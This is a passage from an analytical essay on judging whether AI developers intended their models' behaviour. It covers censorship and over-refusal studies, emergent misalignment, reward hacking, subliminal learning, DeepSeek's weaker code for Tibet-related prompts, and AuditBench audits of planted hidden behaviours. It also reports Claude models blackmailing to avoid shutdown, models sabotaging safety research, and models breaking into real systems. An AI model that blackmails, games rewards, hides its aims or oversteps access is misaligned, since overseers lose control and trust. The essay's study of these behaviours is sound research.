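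Whether a particular company did more than it had to is a separate question. DeepSeek's 36% looks extreme beside the American models but ordinary beside Ernie Bot's 32%. BaiChuan's 60% is high even for a Chinese model. The company may have been unusually eager to comply, or its engineers may have blocked more than they meant to, which is easy to do with a broad filter. Pan and Xu give the example of DeepSeek refusing to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

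### American models that refuse too

American developers have no duty to protect Xi Jinping from criticism, but some of their models still refuse to write it. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Five of these enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The Board sent the requests in English from Australia, with the cloud providers' filters switched off. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the others.

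| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |

By this measure DeepSeek is unremarkable, and the model with the widest gap is American. The two studies are compatible because they asked models for different things. A model might refuse to write a protest flyer out of concern for the protesters, but that concern wouldn't explain a refusal to say who the jailed Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo was. China was also only one of the Board's five restrictive places. An investigator studying censorship should therefore compare answers to factual questions, where there are fewer innocent explanations.

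The results also count against a deliberate policy at some of the American companies. Google made both Gemini models, so a company-wide rule against criticizing kings should have affected both, but one of them never refused. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and only 7.5% of those about the other four freer places. Taiwan has no enforced law of this kind, so Anthropic can't have produced that gap by following local speech laws. Learned caution about any tense political subject would explain it better. (The Board's figures for Taiwan need care, because its table gives Gemini 3 Flash a 25% refusal rate there while the text says it refused none of these requests. Some of the labels were probably swapped.)

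Some models cited local laws when they refused, as Gemini 3 Pro did with Thailand's laws against insulting royalty. The Board rightly treats such explanations as unreliable and says it can't determine the cause of a refusal from outputs alone.

### State media in the training data

A government can also influence a model it has no power over, through the text the model learns from. Waight and colleagues compared CulturaX, a large open collection of web text, with articles that China's government had scripted for newspapers or promoted through an official app. About 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, shared long passages with this material, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached almost 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government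 or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still have taken in most of the copies.

To test the effect of such text, the researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2, which had been trained on little Chinese. After 6,400 scripted articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects, so the influence of the scripted articles went beyond teaching the model more Chinese.

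Nobody outside the companies can repeat this experiment on a commercial model, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence. They asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English, translated each pair of answers into one language, and had nine assistants choose the more favorable answer without knowing its original language. The assistants chose the answer originally given in Chinese 75.3% of the time for questions about China and about half the time for other questions. In a further test of 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language, the less free a country's press was, the more questions in its language tended to produce answers favorable to its government.

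Waight and colleagues concede that each result could have a more innocent explanation, such as Chinese writers being fonder of China regardless of what the state does. They think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, likewise points out that neither this study nor the Oversight Board's shows Beijing deliberately manipulating the American companies' models. Chinese officials did intend the scripted articles to persuade people, but American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, probably did not mean to pass the message on.

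### Telling the causes apart

Refusals, omissions and slanted answers can all favor the same government, but they suggest different causes. A refusal points to post-training or a filter, because ordinary web pages seldom contain apologies for being unable to discuss a subject. When refusals cluster on topics that a law forbids, and foreign models answer the same questions, the restriction is most likely deliberate.

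Omissions and falsehoods are harder to interpret. One Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. This could be a cover-up, but models also invent answers when they lack information, and decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese web. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had complete inaccuracy rates of about 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%, while DeepSeek's rate was about 22%. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* reports signs of censorship bias in every model it tested, so a sanitized answer alone is weak evidence of who made the model. A better test is whether the model can supply the missing facts when a user asks indirectly or in English. If it can, the problem isn't a lack of information, and the investigator should look for something that suppresses the answer.

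A slant that appears mainly in one language suggests that the training data caused it, since the developer and usually the rest of the system are the same in both languages. This is a strong hint rather than proof, because a company could set different rules for its Chinese-speaking users. Solomon Messing, one of Waight's coauthors, repeated the language comparison on current models and found that all of them still gave answers more favorable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. But DeepSeek V4 Pro was overwhelmingly favorable in both languages, and the most favorable of nine models in each. Some of its English answers used official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy".

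A slant that persists in English is harder to explain by Chinese web text alone, and it goes in the direction Chinese law requires. DeepSeek may have trained the model to answer this way, or may have used so much Chinese text that the slant carried over into English. Comparing the model with the version from before post-training, as Bladon and Bent did with Alibaba's Qwen, would help distinguish these explanations.

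## What experiments show about unplanned and planted behavior

Outsiders usually have to guess what a commercial developer wanted. Researchers who train a model for an experiment know what they wanted, so they can see how far the model's behavior departs from it. Some have produced alarming behavior they did not intend. Others have planted a behavior on purpose and had investigators search for it, often without success.

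### From insecure code to hostile answers

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they gave the finished model extra training on a small, specialized dataset. The dataset was 6,000 examples of insecure code, which is code with holes an attacker could exploit. The examples were all about programming, but the model then gave hostile answers on other subjects. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for eradicating humanity.

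This effect is called *emergent misalignment*, a name that describes how the behavior arises. The verdict "emergent", as defined earlier, also requires that a careful developer could not have foreseen the behavior. A developer can therefore negligently permit emergent misalignment, particularly now that the risk is public.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues originally found misaligned answers in 20% of replies to eight questions they had selected, but in 6% of replies to 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Anyone who saw only the results for the eight questions would have thought the effect more than three times as common as it was on the larger set.

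*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the examples presented it as educational. The educational control is more revealing than the rates because its code was nearly the same as the original insecure code, and only the apparent reason for writing it had changed.

One explanation is that the model learns about the author as well as the code. Models train on text by all kinds of writers, and they predict it better if they infer what kind of writer produced it. Someone who provides dangerous code without a warning is probably careless or malicious. Thousands of such examples push the model toward writing like that sort of person, who would presumably give bad advice about money and health too. Writing the same code for a security course doesn't suggest carelessness or malice. A rival explanation is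 that the adjustments that help a model write insecure code also happen to change its other behavior.

Nadaf tested these ideas on a smaller model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen. He gave the original model the same text twice, once attributed to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Blocking this pattern of activity throughout a harmful fine-tune cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results support the idea that the model already had something like a reckless character, which the training brought out. But blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad habit it was being trained on, so the misaligned answers may have disappeared only because the training had no effect.

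The teaching control did not reduce misaligned answers in this model. Versions trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the educational material. Nadaf found a small difference in the expected direction in the first step of training, but it did not appear in what the models later wrote.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the training data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little good training quickly reverses the damage, but most of this apparent recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length.

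Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behavior, from deception to discrimination. For twelve of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no effect, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the bad behavior. But models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in different ways. Earlier work they cite found that training on insecure code tended to make models seek control and violate privacy, while training on wrong advice made them recommend harmful things.

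The kind of harm a model does can therefore mislead anyone trying to infer a motive from it. A model that keeps trying to gain control might look designed to do so, but in this case the researchers had only trained it on bad code. Finding that code in the training data would prove that someone chose it deliberately, but not that they intended the threats or the attempts to gain control.

### When a model learns to cheat

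Few developers would fine-tune a product on thousands of insecure programs, but many train models in ways that allow reward hacking, in which a model earns a reward by cheating instead of solving the problem. For example, a model rewarded for writing programs that pass a set of tests may learn to make a program quit before the tests run.

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks that they could cheat on in this way. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious actors and reason about harmful goals. But when the training instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated but didn't become misaligned in other ways. This resembles Betley's teaching control, where the trained behavior also didn't lead to wider misalignment when the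 context made it seem acceptable.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.3, using 103 coding problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong. Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat, but not in runs where a model never learned to. As before, telling the model that cheating was fine prevented this rise. Jose and Stastny also discuss a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026), who found no measurable benefit from that remedy on the models they tested, so it may not always work.

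These experiments make cheating easier than usual, because the researchers left loopholes open and hinted at them in the prompt. A commercial developer would presumably do neither on purpose. Still, *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that reward hacking can appear in a well-behaved model just from imperfect rewards and enough pressure to score well. If so, a company could end up with a model that sabotages work after asking only for programs that pass their tests. Whether the company was careless would depend partly on how hard it had looked for loopholes.

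### A love of wolves, learned from numbers

A trait can also pass into a model through data that never mentions it. Cloud and colleagues (2025) called this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers, then train a second model, the student, on the rest. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes picks the cat.

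Nief and colleagues found that the effect is more fragile than it first seemed. It depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt. In one test with wolves, they trained a Qwen student under a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers about animals under that same prompt, but in 0.9% under a prompt that called it Qwen.

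This makes subliminal learning a less likely explanation for the habits of a large commercial model, if its developer trains the whole model. Subliminal learning is still possible, because Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, using a fine-tuning service whose methods OpenAI has not published.

Training data that looks harmless may not be, so a developer could read every line and honestly miss the source of a trait. A test with the wrong system prompt can also miss a trait that is obvious with the right one. OpenAI's goblins were easier to trace because the model-written answers that went back into training mentioned the creatures by name, so a word search could find them.

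### DeepSeek's code for Tibet

In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned groups or places that are politically sensitive in China. Uren (2025) covered the finding under the headline *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, which suggests political obedience. People might suspect sabotage because giving Tibetans insecure software could help someone spy on them, whereas a model that refuses to discuss Tibet is following a known rule.

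For CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and varied one line of the system prompt, which said whom the code was for. The line had 121 versions, including one that named no customer or place and one that named a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The researchers sent the model every combination of task and line five times, for 30,250 prompts in all. They ran a downloaded copy of the full model, so no filter in DeepSeek's app or API could have affected the results. Another language model scored each piece of code for security.

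DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt contained no trigger words. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate of severe flaws was 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, which is relative to the 19% baseline; the absolute increase was about eight percentage points.

Each version of the line received 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 flawed answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Even if none of the 120 altered lines had any effect, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance, and CrowdStrike doesn't say whether it allowed for this. But the phrases it lists as having significant effects mention Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), Uyghurs and Tibet, and such a consistent set is unlikely to be due to chance.

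The scoring is a smaller worry. A person checked 85 of the scores and found the scoring model 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code, but that sample is too small to show whether the model was equally accurate when the code mentioned Tibet.

If the effect is real, one explanation is that someone at DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write weak code for groups the Chinese government dislikes. CrowdStrike thinks this is unlikely. It suggests instead that DeepSeek trained the model to follow China's political rules, and that the model learned to associate names such as "Uyghurs" with bad things and so behaved worse when those names appeared. CrowdStrike compares this to emergent misalignment.

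The comparison is reasonable as a guess, but the two effects differ. Betley's narrow training made a model worse on nearly every subject, whereas DeepSeek's supposed training made the model worse when certain names appeared. Domingues and colleagues count something as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it and it isn't just a loss of ability, but CrowdStrike didn't test a version of the model from before its political training. One of its examples, a payment program for a bank in Tibet, also looks partly like incompetence. The code exposed secret values, but it wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to be in, and a saboteur would presumably want the program to run.

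Another example looks more like sabotage. When asked for a website for Uyghurs, the model built a working app with a signup form and an admin panel, but the app didn't check who was using it, so anyone could open the panel. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club produced milder flaws.

Another, more mundane possibility is that a model that has learned to refuse certain customers does a poorer job when it nearly refuses them but helps anyway. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and for Falun Gong this reasoning sometimes included a remark that helping this "sensitive group" might be against policy. The model then planned the code in detail, and in 45% of cases it refused at the last moment. This explanation is only a hypothesis, but researchers could test it by checking whether the code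 is worst when the reasoning mentions policy.

All of these explanations predict bad code for the same names. If DeepSeek's political training covered Tibet and the Uyghurs, any side effect of that training will appear around those subjects, whether or not the trainers intended it. So a pattern that looks targeted may show only which subjects the training covered. The refusals and the bad code should therefore be judged separately. The refusals are probably intended, given Chinese developers' legal duties, but CrowdStrike's results don't show that anyone wanted the bad code.

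Better comparisons would help separate the explanations. CrowdStrike gives baseline rates for two Western models but not their rates when the prompt mentioned Tibet, so readers can't tell whether those models got worse too. It also tested prompts that mentioned the Islamic State, a group that almost every developer would want a model to avoid helping, but gives no separate rate for those prompts. If code for the Islamic State got worse by the same amount, a general reluctance to help disfavored customers would be a better explanation than a plan against China's minorities.

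CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers. It showed the same pattern, often more strongly. Training on another model's answers can apparently pass the behavior on, so a company that builds on such a model could release a product that behaves this way without having considered Tibet at all.

### Searching for a planted behavior

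Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and miss a behavior that someone deliberately planted. To find out how easily this happens, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit the reward system that scored it and to conceal this aim when asked. Four teams then examined the model without knowing its aim, and three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a different exercise, Taylor and colleagues (2025) had teams look for models that deliberately did badly on tests, but sending prompts and reading replies was not enough to identify them.

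Exercises like these need people who don't know the answer, and each group can take part only once. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a software agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They made 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. One behavior was subtly favoring Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another was giving only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent questioned each model at length, then made ten guesses about its planted behavior, and succeeded if any was right.

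| What the agent could use | Share of audits that found the behavior |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, including system prompts | 35.5% |
| Chat plus summaries from an automatic safety audit | 30.9% |
| Chat plus an internal adjustment meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |
| Chat plus many forced openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Chat plus many samples of what the model expects a user to write | 53.2% |
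| Chat plus many pieces of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

When the agent used ordinary chat, which is about what an outside investigator has, nearly two thirds of the audits failed. The three best tools made the model produce something other than a normal answer, and needed no view of its inner workings. For instance, when the agent had the Anthropic flatterer write the user's side of a conversation, the model invented users from Anthropic, which led the agent to test how it treated them. Many commercial chatbots don't let outsiders prompt the model this way.

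Access to the model's internals helped less than one might expect, and mostly with the easier models. Success also depended on how the researchers planted the behavior. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that learned their behavior from documents describing it and received the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded only 22.2% of the time with models that learned from example conversations and received the stronger training. Developers commonly train commercial models on example conversations, so a developer with something to hide might well produce the kind of model on which the agent succeeded less often.

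A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that nobody planted anything. Suppose we start out thinking there is an even chance that a model has a planted behavior. If audits like these find such behaviors 35.5% of the time and never raise false alarms, an audit that finds nothing lowers the chance only from 50% to about 39%. At 22.2%, it would still be about 44%. (A better investigator would change these figures. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may make better use of the tools.)

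Tools sometimes hurt the agent's performance by misleading it. The adjustment for honesty often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time on. Even good evidence did not always help. The automatic audit's summaries directly described one model becoming wildly cheerful as a conversation went on, but the agent mistook this for flattery.

AuditBench cannot show how often an investigator would accuse an innocent developer, because every model in it had a planted behavior. The agent also wasn't asked whether someone had planted what it found. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that their models kept whatever quirks they had before the behaviors were planted, so an auditor might find a fault that nobody put there. An auditor who discovers that a model favors Russia still has to show where the bias came from.

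Even developers, who have far better access than any outsider, can fail to find the source of a behavior. In 2026 Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public code repository while repeatedly writing that everything around it was simulated. Anthropic first said that the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. After re-running parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning was biased toward finishing the task, and that it should not have relied on what they wrote about their own beliefs.

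Anthropic then searched the model's training for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. The bias did not grow during reinforcement learning, which suggests that the rewards were not directly encouraging it. Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed anything so severe. This account comes from the model's own developer, but METR, an outside evaluation group, has agreed to investigate independently. If Anthropic could not trace the behavior even with access to the model and its training records, an outsider's failure to find an innocent cause is weak evidence that a developer intended the behavior.

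### When someone else planted it

A planted behavior may also come from outside the company. In data poisoning, an attacker slips material into the training data to change how a model behaves. The attacker then intended the behavior, and the developer at most failed to take reasonable care with its data.

Nief and colleagues mention the concern that malicious actors could hide signals in training data through subliminal learning. Their results suggest this would be unreliable, because the effect depends heavily on training details and the system prompt. One AuditBench model shows another route. It added hidden messages about AI welfare to its output, but only when the task appeared to be writing training data for other models. A developer who bought such data could unknowingly train a model on those messages.

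Poisoning is hard to distinguish from a developer's own plan by examining the model, because both can produce a specific behavior with a specific trigger. Records of where the training data came from are more useful. If the harmful examples arrived in a batch from outside, the developer is much less likely to have intended the behavior, although an employee could have chosen that batch knowingly. The state-scripted articles in Chinese web text are a milder form of this problem.

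### Good behavior that failed to appear

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt an inference critics sometimes make, that a company can't have cared about a decent behavior its model lacks. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic had trained them to behave well, but almost entirely in ordinary conversations, whereas the tests let them take actions such as sending emails. Kutasov and colleagues think this gap in the training was largely responsible, and that in unfamiliar situations the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining, perhaps including science fiction about dangerous AI.

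The developers tried the obvious fix, fine-tuning a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a temptation much like those in the tests. Misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%. An outsider who saw the 15% rate might well conclude that nobody had tried to fix the problem. When the examples also showed the assistant explaining its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Both attempts took similar effort, so the difference in results is weak evidence of how much the developers cared.

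A good score can mislead in the same way. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the ones in the tests, its blackmail rate dropped to nearly zero, but it still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

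The same training can also affect different models differently. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained each of two models on documents describing a different set of values, then gave both identical training in good behavior. The models could end up with different values, and an investigator who compared only the later training would find nothing to explain the difference.

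Training can even have the opposite of its intended effect. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that described cheating on coding tests as a helpful way to expose flaws, then let it learn to cheat. They hoped the documents would keep the cheating from spreading into worse behavior. When they questioned the model, it seemed to have accepted the idea. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. Someone who found such documents in the files of a company whose model behaved badly might take them as proof that the company wanted it to misbehave.

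"We tried and it didn't work" is also a convenient excuse, and outsiders can't check it by testing the model. A developer that did try should have the training examples, the dates it used them, and the results of any tests it ran afterwards.

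## Reading what developers write, say and disclose

A company's records can show things that no test of its model can, such as whether anyone discussed a behavior before users found it. But people write records for many reasons, including to instruct staff, reassure customers or avoid blame. An investigator should therefore ask, as a historian would, who wrote each record, when, for whom and with what interest, and what else could confirm it. The table applies these questions to the records that usually appear in disputes about AI, starting with those that bear most directly on intent.

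| Record | Who writes it, when and for whom | Interest that may color it | What could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal instructions from before the event | Managers, for staff who must act on them | Usually little, unless the writer expects a lawsuit | Drafts, approvals, replies |
| Training guidelines and reward criteria | Policy and training teams, for raters and engineers | Little, since raters need clear rules | The ratings and the reward code |
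| Change logs | Engineers or software, at the time of the change | Little, but entries seldom give reasons | Comparing versions of the code |
| Published system prompts | Product staff, for the model and later the public | The company chooses what to publish | The model's own recital, over many runs |
| Model specifications | Policy staff, for the public and often for training | Looking responsible | The model's behavior, internal guidelines |
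| Incident reports | The company, afterwards, for critics and customers | Limiting the blame | Access logs, timing of the outputs |
| Executives' remarks | Leaders, at any time, for staff, investors or fans | Depends on the audience | Whether a matching decision followed |
| Anonymous accounts | Current or former staff, usually afterwards, for reporters | Conscience, loyalty or a grudge | Documents, a second witness |

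The records are ranked by how close they usually are to the decision, but there are exceptions. McCormick's comment about his molders was only an executive's remark, but it gave the purpose of a specific purchase. A late recollection like Shapiro's can also matter a great deal if the witness took the order himself.

It matters when a statement was written, because someone writing before a scandal doesn't yet know what will need defending. xAI's statements about Grok all came afterwards, when the company had a reputation to protect. Even honest accounts get tidier with time. In *Capturing the unobservable in AI development* (2024), Wu argues that auditors who arrive after a model is finished, and rely on interviews and official documents, miss which alternatives the developers considered and why they rejected them. Those alternatives are often the best evidence of intent. For example, an investigator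 would want to know why a team turned down a safer design that cost the same.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages. It defined which chatbot behaviors staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's AI products. The document listed approvals from Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, according to the Reuters story, which Global News carried as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*.

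The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to describe a child as attractive, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but made an exception that let a bot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. A bot could also invent a story that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, as long as it added that the story was untrue.

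Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role-play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said such conversations should never have been allowed. He also said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised. Meta declined to comment on the examples about race and the royal, or to release the updated document.

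In The Verge's *Meta’s AI policies let chatbots get romantic with minors*, Stone is quoted as saying that the policies themselves prohibited sexualizing children. He said that teams working through hypothetical cases had separately written hundreds of examples, notes and annotations, and that the ones in question were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". So Meta admitted that the words existed but denied that they stated its policy. The admission is easy to believe because it hurt the company, but the denial needs checking since Meta stood to benefit from it.

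### What a written permission proves

A written rule permitting a behavior is much stronger evidence that the developer allowed it than the behavior itself. Suppose chatbots flirt with minors at 90% of the companies that permit it and at 60% of those that don't, because models pick up flirting from fiction. Seeing a company's bot flirt with minors then multiplies the odds that the company permitted it by only 1.5 (90 ÷ 60). A thousand more examples from the same bot would hardly change this, since they would fit both explanations equally well. But an investigator would almost never find a written rule permitting the flirting at a company where nobody had allowed it.

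A written rule also makes it very hard to call the behavior emergent, because someone must have thought of the behavior to write a rule about it. Whoever wrote Meta's rules had even considered where to set the limit. Engadget's *An internal Meta AI document said chatbots could have 'sensual' conversations* reports that the rules allowed "romantic or sensual" talk but not descriptions of sexual actions.

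The same line helps sort the behavior of Meta's bots. In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal had found that the bots included sexualized underage characters and took part in graphic sexual role-play. The leaked rules allowed romantic talk with a child, but even they prohibited graphic role-play with one, so that role-play was a failure of control.

However, the rules show that the company permitted romantic talk, not that it wanted it. According to the document, the standards did not necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers. A company might write the same rule because it wanted teenagers to spend more time with the bots, or because a broad ban would have made the bots refuse harmless requests about love stories. In the first case the romance is a means and therefore intended, while in the second it is a foreseen side effect.

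It is also unclear who had the authority to write the examples. If a junior employee added them after the chief ethicist had signed off, the approvals prove little about them. If they were in the draft that went to the chief ethicist, "erroneous" would have to mean that several departments missed them or agreed to them. The Verge noted that Stone did not explain who had added the notes. The document's edit history would probably answer this. Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded every draft, marked-up revision and final version by September 19, along with a list of the products the standards governed and the guidelines for evaluators.

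Those evaluator guidelines matter because a rule in a document affects a model only if somebody uses it. A contractor scoring answers would probably look for the nearest example before a general policy, so a mistaken example could shape a model more than the correct rule above it. Meta's contractors do seem to work from such documents. Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* reports that Business Insider later obtained the stricter guidelines that contractors were reportedly using to train the bots. Someone would need the ratings from before August 2025 to show that contractors used the old examples in the same way.

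Meta's explanation is weakest for the passages it didn't remove. It called the examples about children errors and removed them, but in these accounts it never called the race example an error, even after a reporter pointed it out. That makes it more likely that the exception was deliberate, but it doesn't show that Meta wanted racist text. Meta may have wanted a bot that would argue any position a user asked it to, and the writers may have accepted this example as one result.

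### What the New Mexico lawsuit added

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that its platforms exposed children to sexual exploitation. The case gave the state a legal right to demand internal records, and the two sides fought over which ones. Business Insider's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reports that the state accused Meta of refusing to produce all its records on the chatbots. Meta's lawyers replied that the records were irrelevant and not covered by an earlier court order.

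*Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (DZRH News, 2026) carries Reuters' account of emails and messages that became public in January 2026. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions portrayed as under 18. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for".

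These messages are more useful than later interviews would be, because the writers were trying to influence a decision that was still open. They show what safety staff feared and that some senior people shared the concern. But an objection is only indirect evidence of what the people on the other side wanted.

In two messages from March 2024 that bear more directly on the leaked rules, employees wrote that staff were working on "Romance AI chatbots" that users under 18 would be allowed to use. If that is accurate, romance with minors was a product plan more than a year before Reuters saw the standards, which makes it harder to dismiss every romantic example as a stray note. The messages don't cover everything in the standards, though. The plan could have been aimed at 17-year-olds, and none of the messages Reuters describes shows anyone wanting a bot to tell an eight-year-old that his body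 was beautiful.

The state chose which documents to cite, and Stone accused it of "cherry-picking". That concern is reasonable for any filing by one side in a lawsuit, but Meta has the rest of the correspondence and could point to whatever the state left out.

According to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, Damon McCoy, an expert witness in the case, also cited Meta's internal tests, in which its chatbots broke the company's content policies up to 67% of the time. That figure is the worst result, not the average. A high failure rate is evidence of poor control, and it counts somewhat against Meta having designed those answers, since its policies prohibited them.

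In the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (August 6, 2026), Judge Bryan Biedscheid noted that Meta had argued at length that teenagers work hard to get around its safety tools, yet "expressed exasperated surprise" that users did not use the chatbots as instructed. He found such misuse "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected". He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots, and to stop adults from simulating such interactions with minors. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* notes that the order applies only in New Mexico and that Meta has said it will appeal.

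The judge set these limits because he found that Meta should have expected the misuse. He didn't need to decide whether anyone at Meta had wanted sexualized conversations with children.

### What an executive is said to have wanted

The Reuters headline was about Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, but the documents cited in the January filing include no message or memo written by him. Other people reported his wishes, some more directly than others.

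According to a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024, Zuckerberg wanted the company to emphasize "choice and non-censorship", to be "less restrictive than proposed", and to let adults have "racier" conversations about sex. Whoever wrote the summary was recording a recent discussion for colleagues, who could have corrected it. In March, an employee wrote that staff had pushed for parental controls that could turn the chatbots off, but that the leaders of the AI group refused, "stating Mark decision". The employee was reporting what the leaders said Zuckerberg had decided, so either the employee or the leaders could have been mistaken. The leaders also had a motive to invoke his name, because it would end the argument.

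The documents also contain evidence in Meta's favor. In another February message, an employee relayed Zuckerberg's view that the companions should not have sexually explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and that adults should not have romantic interactions with bots portrayed as minors. Stone cited this message in Meta's defense. It is secondhand, like the unfavorable reports about Zuckerberg, and deserves the same weight.

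Together, the reports suggest an executive who wanted fewer restrictions in general and some firm limits for minors. That motive makes a permissive standard less surprising, but it doesn't show that he knew about the examples Reuters found. An employee who had heard only "less restrictive" might have written rules that went further than he wanted.

A developer's remark is stronger evidence of intent when it specifies a particular result and a matching decision follows. Musk's promise to change Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilization met both conditions. His general complaints about "woke" AI are weaker evidence because they could explain almost any shift to the right.

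### Published standards for a model's behavior

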